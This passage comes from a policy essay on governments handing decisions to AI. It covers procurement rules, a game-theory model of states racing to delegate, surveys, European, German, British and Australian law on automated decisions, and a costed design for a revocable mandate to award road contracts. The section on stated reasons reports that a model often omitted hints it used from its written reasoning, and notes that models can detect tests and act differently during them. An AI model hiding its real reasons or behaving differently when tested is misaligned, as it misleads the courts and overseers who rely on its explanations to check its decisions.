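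Purchasing rules also favour quick deals. Federal agencies usually buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which is meant for ordinary commercial goods. It treats the government much like any other customer, so an agency has little power to demand details of how a company trained its model. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, argues that agencies should instead negotiate contracts for AI that supports important decisions. That would take longer, but it would let agencies insist on audits. DOGE's tool, for example, ran mainly on Gemini, and the government couldn't fully know what had shaped its advice.

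A supplier has a reason to care about decision quality if failures are public and customers can switch suppliers. If errors stay hidden or a ministry can't switch, the supplier gains more from a good demonstration than from improving decisions.

### A race between two states

Rivalry between states can push both to delegate decisions to AI even if both would prefer not to. Suppose two hostile states each choose between slower human decisions and faster AI decisions in military and diplomatic planning. The invented numbers below measure how well each state does overall.

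| | State B keeps human decisions | State B delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| State A keeps human decisions | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| State A delegates to AI | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps decisions with humans, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by waiting. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by waiting. Delegating is better for A either way, and the same goes for B. So both delegate and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The loss might come from accidents that nobody has time to stop, or from citizens losing influence.

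Visible errors can reverse the result. In this game, delegating always gains a state 1 point, so any added loss of more than 1 point makes it a bad choice. Suppose the AI system's mistakes become public and a government loses 1.5 points because people trust it less. Delegating alone now brings 2.5 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get if both states kept human decisions. If its rival has delegated, delegating too brings 0.5, which is less than the 1 it would get by keeping human decisions, so both states keep them. But a leader who can hide the mistakes may ignore the harm they do, even though the country still suffers it.

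An agreement can work too if each side can check the other. Suppose the states play this game every year for ten years, and each promises to keep human decisions for as long as the other does. Compared with keeping the agreement, a state that cheats gains 1 point a year until its rival notices and delegates as well, then loses 1 point a year. If the rival notices after two years, the cheat gains 2 points and loses 8, but if it takes seven years, the cheat gains 7 and loses 3. Inspectors have to catch cheating in less than five years to make it a net loss.

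That may be difficult, because software is easier to hide than missiles, and a state could have an officer approve every AI decision without reading it. Inspectors might look at how long approvals take. If an officer approves a 40-page plan in ten seconds, the officer hasn't read it and the AI is in effect making the decision.

The dilemma also depends on the payoffs. If the AI system makes such bad mistakes that a state delegating alone gets only 2.5, neither state has a reason to start. If AI decisions are so good that both states get 5 when both delegate, both should delegate and there is no dilemma. A leader who says that rivalry leaves no choice is making a claim about how well the AI system decides and should have evidence for it. But leaders who believe they are in such a race will act as if they are, even if they are wrong. Skerry notes that the Trump administration presented its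 AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a "roadmap to victory" in "the AI race".

### Where speed really matters

Speed is a decisive reason to give an AI system authority when harm will happen before a competent person can act. A short-range rocket may land within a minute of launch, and an intruder's software can spread through a ministry's network while the security officer is reading the alert. Even then, a government can limit that authority. It can let a system shoot down incoming rockets but not fire back, or disconnect an infected computer but not attack the suspected source.

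A nuclear crisis also leaves little time, but a hasty mistake could be catastrophic. In Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2 was far more likely to use nuclear weapons when the games had deadlines, so time pressure is a poor reason to let it decide. Leaders would gain more from measures that give them extra minutes, such as forces that can survive a first strike.

A tax office that takes a week to decide a claim gives no rival state an advantage. Fast drafting also saves less time than it seems to, because a federal rule still has to go through public comment, review and often a lawsuit. If AI cuts the drafting of a rule from six months to one, but losing in court sets the agency back two years, using AI saves time on average only if it raises the chance of losing by less than about 21 percentage points. For an urgent safety rule, the agency would also have to count the accidents during any delay.

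### What the public asks for

Some politicians can point to public demand. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. In Europe, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of respondents in Britain and 60% in the United States were against.

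The survey question combines two ideas, so someone who only wanted fewer politicians might have said yes. The survey covered around 250 people per country, so each national figure could be off by about six points through chance alone. It also came before ChatGPT, when few people had used anything like the systems that governments now have. In 2019, IE University had asked Europeans a different question, whether to let AI make important decisions about running their country, and only 25% were in favour.

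The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how the public could help govern AI, surveys about 1,000 people from dozens of countries in each round of its Global Dialogues. In 2025, participants tended to trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, though trust in representatives is low in many countries. People may also trust a chatbot because it helps them with a letter or a recipe, which is little evidence that they want it to set their taxes. The survey runs online, so it misses people who never use the internet.

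Public support for AI in government seems to depend heavily on the task. When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, roughly 70% accepted at least a small role for AI in searching for fraud in benefit claims, while about 60% wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. The difference is sensible because fraud searches are easier to check. But the people in these surveys had no figures on how well AI does either job, so their answers measure their trust in AI and their distrust of politicians. In elections, candidates who promised to follow an AI system have won very few votes.

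### What slows governments down

Courts are probably the strongest check on the use of AI to write regulations in the United States. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, agencies must explain a proposed rule, answer significant comments and justify the final version. A court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Ascher (2026) argues in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that an agency might also break the law by approving AI reasoning without examining it, even if the rule contains no obvious error. No court had tested that argument when Ascher made it in February.

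Judicial review is partly a check on decision quality, because an agency that knows a judge will read its reasons has to make them coherent. But courts see only the rules that someone challenges. They also check the reasons for a rule rather than its results, and language models are very good at writing reasons. When an agency uses AI, courts may also find it hard to tell why it decided as it did. Jones and Ünel warn in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that greater efficiency may come with less transparency.

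Poor technology slows good and bad uses of AI more evenly. The Department of Transportation acknowledged in its *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) that it lacked some of the core technical capabilities needed to use AI on a large scale, only months before its general counsel called the department fully enabled to draft rules with AI. Experts quoted by Newhouse (2025) said that agencies need people who understand AI, but that many had left or lost their jobs in the staff cuts. Bad data can usefully stop a ministry from automating decisions that the system would get wrong, but it can also stop a good flood system because two agencies store their gauge readings in different formats.

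Unions and officials resist AI for both good and self-interested reasons. A union helped claimants end Michigan's false fraud findings, and officials who write rules may be the first to notice that a draft would make trains less safe. But a union also has to protect its members' jobs, so it may oppose a system that decides better than they do. A minister who gives road contracts to friends has an even stronger reason to keep AI out of procurement, and may argue strongly for human judgement.

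## What the law allows and how a revocable mandate could be built

Few laws forbid a government from letting an AI system make decisions. Most relevant laws in force in late 2026 allow it in individual cases, as long as a statute authorises it or people can ask an official to review the decision. None of the laws described here requires the system to decide better than the officials it replaces, so a government that wants that requirement has to write it into the mandate.

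### European limits on automated decisions

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. Governments mostly need the last exception, so an agency can't automate benefit refusals on its own initiative, but a parliament can pass such a law telling it to.

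Having an official sign every output may not be enough to escape Article 22. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who had been unable to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender a poor report on her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender decided. The court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score could count as the decision if benefits officials nearly always act on it. The court set no threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on the score, so an agency would be wise to record how often its officials depart from it.

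The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22, which EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text by the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations end.

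The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets public benefits, assessing asylum applications and helping judges apply the law. Public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system, according to a commentary on the act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. These duties now start on 2 December 2027, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system already in service by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A ministry that launches a benefits system in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the duties apply, which gives ministries a reason to launch before the December deadline.

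Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives much protection to a construction company that loses a road contract. The GDPR protects people rather than companies, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include public procurement. Albania's plan to use AI in tenders would therefore fall largely outside both laws even if Albania were already in the EU.

### Germany, Britain and Australia

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue an administrative act entirely by machine if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. An authority could automate a fixed penalty for late filing under this rule, but not a decision on a permit that it "may" refuse to protect the character of a street.

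This keeps a person in the cases that call for one, but it confines full automation to decisions that an ordinary program could have made decades ago. A language model would add most where the law calls for judgement, but section 35a limits it to an advisory role in those cases. A legislature can allow more automation by replacing discretion with fixed rules. Suppose an office may waive a debt in cases of hardship. Parliament could instead order it to waive the debts of everyone who earns less than €1,200 a month, and a machine could then decide. But no official could then waive the debt of a woman who earns €1,250 and has just lost her home.

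Britain has moved towards correcting decisions afterwards. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 and generally permits fully automated decisions with serious effects, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest them, and provide human intervention on request. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as "meaningful human involvement", so a future minister could lower the standard without a new act. The system also works only for people who notice a mistake and have the energy to complain.

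Australian courts have had to consider whether a machine's output is a decision. In a 2018 case, a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to let him settle his debt for a lump sum. The Full Federal Court held that the tax office had made no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which helps agencies prepare new laws, says that a system may make an administrative decision only if legislation expressly allows it. The law must also name a natural person, by title, who has ultimate responsibility, and it usually treats the system's decision as that person's own. Unlike Germany, Australia doesn't rule out automating discretionary decisions, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person to hold a licence. But Senate committees check whether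 the software would apply fixed criteria to cases that officials should judge individually.

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions, although the Robodebt inquiry recommended one in 2023. In July 2026 the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* announced that the attorney-general would develop a framework. On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which would require agencies to tell people when automation determined an outcome and let officials override it. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill as a way to prevent another Robodebt. The government is unlikely to support it, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

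Meanwhile, the Australian parliament has authorised automation for one large programme, the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which had about 774,000 participants in March. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the plan as introduced, which would allow software to pay or reject claims and approve some participants' support plans, and allow the minister to add other kinds of decision by legislative instrument. The government says the minister would add each kind only after work to show that it suits automation. That order is sensible if the work includes comparing the software's decisions with those of staff.

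A later amendment requires the scheme's agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026) reports that the bill passed on 19 August. Participants could read about the software in a week, but they would hardly have time to get a bad plan changed.

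### Whether software can hold an office

American courts have limited the delegation of government power but have not yet applied those limits to AI. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set binding working hours for their competitors, because it gave public power to private parties with interests of their own. In 2025 the Court upheld a telephone and internet fund that relies on a private administrator's calculations, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions. An agency that takes advice from a company's AI model is probably safe under these rulings. If the agency let the model decide without reviewing its decisions, opponents could argue that it had delegated its power to the supplier.

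The US Constitution also limits who may hold office. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that administrative law judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission were officers who needed a proper appointment, because they held continuing posts and had significant authority. An AI system that issued similar rulings would have similar authority, but the Constitution requires officers to take an oath, which implies that they are people.

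Albania seems to offer a test of what the law allows, since its government gave software a minister's title. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) reports that the software, Diella, is called Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, and that a human expert will review its recommendations at each of four stages of a tender. Because Prime Minister Rama remains responsible for Diella, the arrangement avoids conflicting with the constitution's rule on who can be a minister, but only as long as the title carries no power.

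Suppose Diella awarded a road contract by itself. A losing firm could argue that no minister had made the award. A court might agree and cancel the award, or it might treat the award as legally Rama's. Either way, Diella would not legally hold the office.

The Australian wording describes the arrangement more accurately, because it lets software determine the outcome without treating the software as an official. But it makes one person responsible for thousands of decisions she never saw, which is fair only if she can stop the system and gets enough information to know when she should.

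### What administrative law can teach

Caputo suggests applying several of the rules for agencies to AI, starting with the requirement that Congress give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. American courts have applied this requirement leniently. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking such a principle only in 1935, and Congress can meet the requirement with little more than an instruction to act in the public interest. That instruction would be too vague for an AI system because it would leave the priorities to the model, and the models that divided the Spanish budget chose very different ones.

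Caputo also suggests barring the delegation of some powers, or at least keeping them under close human instruction. His examples include thresholds for critical risks and the military use of autonomous AI. Another candidate is the power to interpret the mandate. In 2024, American courts stopped deferring to an agency's reading of the statute that gives it power. Similarly, an AI system shouldn't make the final decision about what its mandate covers.

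Public comment can supply facts that the decision-maker lacks. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a food safety rule on smoked whitefish because the Food and Drug Administration had not disclosed the studies behind the rule or answered a comment that the required heat would make the fish unsellable. A ministry could likewise have to publish its evidence before changing how its AI system scores bids, and answer builders who point out a problem.

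Judges can also catch a bad decision without being experts. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a requirement that cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, so the judges didn't need to work out how many lives airbags would save.

### Are a model's stated reasons its real ones?

The comparison with agencies is weakest on reasons. An agency has to give the reasons it really acted on, and courts can sometimes catch a false one. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the US census because the official reason, to help enforce voting rights, seemed contrived. Emails and testimony showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question before his staff looked for a reason to add it.

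A language model's explanation is more text from the same model, and it may leave out what produced the answer. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers put hints to the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may leave out less, but they also write more convincing explanations, so a court can't assume that a coherent reason is the real one.

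Caputo hopes that tools for reading a model's internal workings could eventually give more assurance than people get from human agencies. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, is more doubtful about systems far more capable than people, which might avoid obvious violations of the law while committing others that nobody can find. Models can also often detect tests and behave differently during them.

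One advantage of software over a minister is that a court can rerun it with different inputs. Suppose the system says it rejected a builder's bid because the completion date was too late. The court can substitute an earlier date and rerun the evaluation. If the builder now wins, the date affected the decision. The court can also change something that should be irrelevant, such as the builder's name, and see whether the result changes.

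This test needs the exact version of the model and everything the model read at the time, so the ministry has to keep both. It also needs repeated runs, because a model's answers can vary by chance. Even then, the test can mislead by missing a genuine reason. If the bid was rejected for being both late and too expensive, the builder would still lose if only the date were changed.

### Getting people to accept the rules

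Reasons also affect whether people accept a decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that power is rightful, whether or not it is. It proposes that institutions people already recognise should make the rules for AI systems, that the rules should be in plain language with a public record of every change, and that people should be able to get an impartial review. A ministry could meet the first condition by having parliament debate the scoring rules publicly and adopt them, rather than leaving them to a supplier.

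The paper cites a study in China in which putting a policy into legal form made people see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as being heard, had a larger effect. The study supports giving policies legal form, but it is equally a warning that good procedure can make people accept a bad rule. The paper also warns of "legitimacy-washing", where an organisation publishes policies and sets up review boards that change little.

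AI systems increasingly help to write rules as well as apply them. Kolt points out that a system that can influence its own rules could make them more lenient. The document Anthropic calls a constitution, which guides the behaviour of its Claude models, lists several of those models as authors, and they wrote some of the first drafts. Anthropic invited them to help, so this is not evidence of scheming, but a ministry should still keep its procurement system, and any other system built on the same model, from drafting the terms on which parliament will judge the procurement system.

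Enforcement could change too. People now often break minor rules without anyone noticing, and Kolt worries that AI agents could detect and punish every breach. That would leave less room for civil disobedience and could punish people before they had a chance to challenge an unjust law. If a legislature set a parking fine expecting officials to catch one offender in fifty, it would have to reconsider the fine before letting software catch all of them.

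### A mandate for awarding road contracts

Suppose a roads ministry awards 1,000 repair contracts a year, worth €200,000 each on average. Officials sometimes take bribes, and an AI system has chosen cheaper bids of the same quality in a trial run alongside their work. The table sets out a mandate parliament could give the system.

| Part of the mandate | What it requires | Failure it prevents | Cost |
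|---|---|---|---|
| Aims set by law | Parliament fixes how much price and quality count | The supplier or an official quietly chooses the priorities | A bad weight stays until parliament changes it |
| Scope | The system may score bids for repairs under €500,000, and do nothing else | It starts writing specifications or contacting bidders | Officials keep the largest contracts, where bribes may be biggest |
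| Tests before each extension | It must do better than officials in one region before moving to the next | The ministry expands a system that only looked good in a demonstration | Other regions wait, even if it works |
| A responsible official | The head of procurement answers for the system and can suspend it at once | Nobody has to explain or stop a run of bad awards | She may suspend a good system to protect herself |
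| Appeal | Losing bidders see their scores and can complain before anyone signs | A wrong award becomes final | Awards take longer, and some firms complain as a tactic |
| Outside audit | Auditors recheck a sample of awards and every change to the system's instructions | Someone rigs the system in secret | Auditors need time, money and access to trade secrets |
| A second supplier | Another company's system scores the same bids | The ministry depends on one company and misses its errors | The ministry pays twice |
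| Expiry | The mandate ends after five years unless parliament renews it | The system keeps its power because nobody acts | A good system can lapse in an unrelated political dispute |
| Working staff | Officials still decide 100 contracts a year, chosen by lot | Nobody can take the work back | Salaries, and possibly worse awards in those 100 cases |

The weights given to price and quality can decide who wins a contract. Suppose one builder's bid scores 100 for price and 60 for quality, and another's scores 80 for price and 90 for quality. If price counts for 70% of the total, the cheaper builder wins by 88 points to 83. If price counts for half, the better builder wins by 85 to 80. The winner changes when the weight on price crosses 60%, so if the weight is near that point, anyone who can move it by a few points can choose who gets the contract. Parliament should therefore set the weight,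 and the ministry should not be able to adjust it after the bids arrive.

Quality is harder to test than price because potholes take years to appear. The first extension would have to rely on the final bill and on engineers' inspections after a year. A later extension could use the condition of the road after three or four years. To keep the test fair, parliament should set the passing standard before the results come in.

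EU law already requires public buyers to wait at least ten days between announcing the winner of a larger contract and signing it, and the appeal could use this pause. During that time, the system's award could be a default decision that takes effect unless the responsible official blocks it or a bidder complains. A review board that receives a complaint could rerun the evaluation on the saved version of the system and correct the award before work starts. As with benefit appeals, repeated findings of the same fault should suspend the faulty criterion for every tender.

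The responsible official can't read 1,000 files closely, so punishing her for each mistaken award would be unfair. She can fairly answer for how the ministry runs the system: whether she acted on the auditors' warnings, who had access to the system's instructions, and how fast she stopped it when something went wrong. The supplier should be liable under its contract for faults it hid. If a minister overrules her and orders the system turned back on, the order should be public and in the minister's name.

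### What audits and a second supplier can catch

If auditors check 60 awards at random and 5% of all awards are wrong, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad award, which is enough to reveal a widespread fault. But if someone has rigged a single contract among the 1,000, there is only a 6% chance that the sample includes it. The auditors therefore also have to inspect the record of changes to the system's instructions, and submit invented bids that are hard to tell from real ones to see how the system treats them.

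A second system can check every award, but the check is only useful if the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose each system picks the wrong winner in 30 of 1,000 contracts a year. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same contract roughly once a year. The ministry's staff would have about 58 disagreements to review, and those would contain nearly all the errors. But if the systems share two-thirds of their errors and make the same wrong choice each time, 20 bad awards will go through without any disagreement.

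Kolt writes that most AI agents will probably run on a handful of base models, which is a reason to expect them to share errors. Two companies may sell the ministry different products built on the same model. The contract should require the two systems to use different base models, and the ministry should measure how often they make the same mistake. Any AI assistant the review board uses should also run on a different base model from the one that made the award. Otherwise, it may accept the award's reasoning because it would have reasoned the same way.

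The second supplier also makes it easier to leave the first, as long as the ministry owns the records and instructions and can move them. The ministry could test the switch by letting the second system make the awards for a month each year, since an untested switch may fail when it is needed.

### How to make a mandate revocable

EU law already contains a revocable mandate of this general kind, though it is given to people rather than an AI system. Under the amended AI Act, the European Commission may change certain details of the law by itself for five years. It must report on its use of this power at least nine months before the period ends. The European Parliament or the member states in the Council can revoke the power at any time, and each change takes effect only if neither objects within three months.

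An AI mandate could copy the reporting deadline and the right to revoke at any time, but it should not copy the renewal rule. The Commission's power continues for another five years unless one of the two bodies opposes it, which is reasonable for an institution that parliaments can question. An AI system's authority should instead end unless parliament votes for another term after seeing the auditors' report. A one-time extension of a few months would keep a good system from lapsing because of an election.

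Revocation also leaves past decisions in place. When the EU takes back the Commission's power, the changes already in force remain valid. Similarly, if parliament withdraws the procurement system in June, the ministry is still bound by the contracts it signed in May. The mandate should therefore let the ministry end a contract cheaply if a court finds that someone rigged the award.

The hardest part is keeping people who can do the work. If each official used to handle 20 contracts a year, the 100 contracts that officials still decide are enough to keep five officials practised. A lottery chooses those contracts, so at each renewal parliament can also compare officials' recent decisions with the system's to see whether the system is still better. But the five could not take over everything at once, because about 83 contracts come up each month and they can handle eight. The ministry would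 need a plan to postpone less urgent repairs, switch to the second supplier, or borrow staff while the five train others.

These safeguards are worth paying for only if the system makes enough decisions. If it gets the same roads for 3% less, it would save €6 million on the ministry's €200 million. Leaving 100 contracts with officials would give up €600,000 of that. If the audits, the second supplier and the five officials cost €1.5 million, the ministry would still save €3.9 million. A town that spends €4 million a year on roads could save only €120,000 and couldn't afford such safeguards alone. It could share them with other towns or leave the decisions with its staff, but it shouldn't adopt the system without the safeguards.

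### Where the mandate fails in war and strategy

Some military decisions, such as whether to shoot down incoming rockets, fit the mandate fairly well. The aim is clear, engineers can test the system on a firing range, and its authority can expire every year. Nobody can appeal in the few seconds before it fires, so outside investigators would have to review each use afterwards. Their review could not undo a mistake, which could include shooting down an airliner.

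The decision to start or escalate a war is much harder to delegate, because most parts of the mandate stop working. Parliament can't sensibly fix in advance how many soldiers' lives an ally's border is worth. Too few similar wars have happened to test the system on. The scoring rules can't be public, since an enemy would use them to work out how far it could go without provoking a response. The auditors would therefore be a small group sworn to secrecy. A second system would help reveal disagreements, but no one could check in time which of the two was right. If the mandate's expiry date is public, the enemy can wait for it, and if it falls in the middle of the war, parliament will feel that it has to renew.

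In national strategy, revoking the mandate may achieve little. Suppose a system with a five-year mandate decides that a country should build railways instead of roads. By the time the mandate comes up for renewal, the government has bought the land and dug half the tunnels. Parliament can dismiss the system, but it would still have to finish the railways or write off the money. Parliament could instead approve each line separately, with the system's cost forecasts on record, but the system would then be only an adviser.
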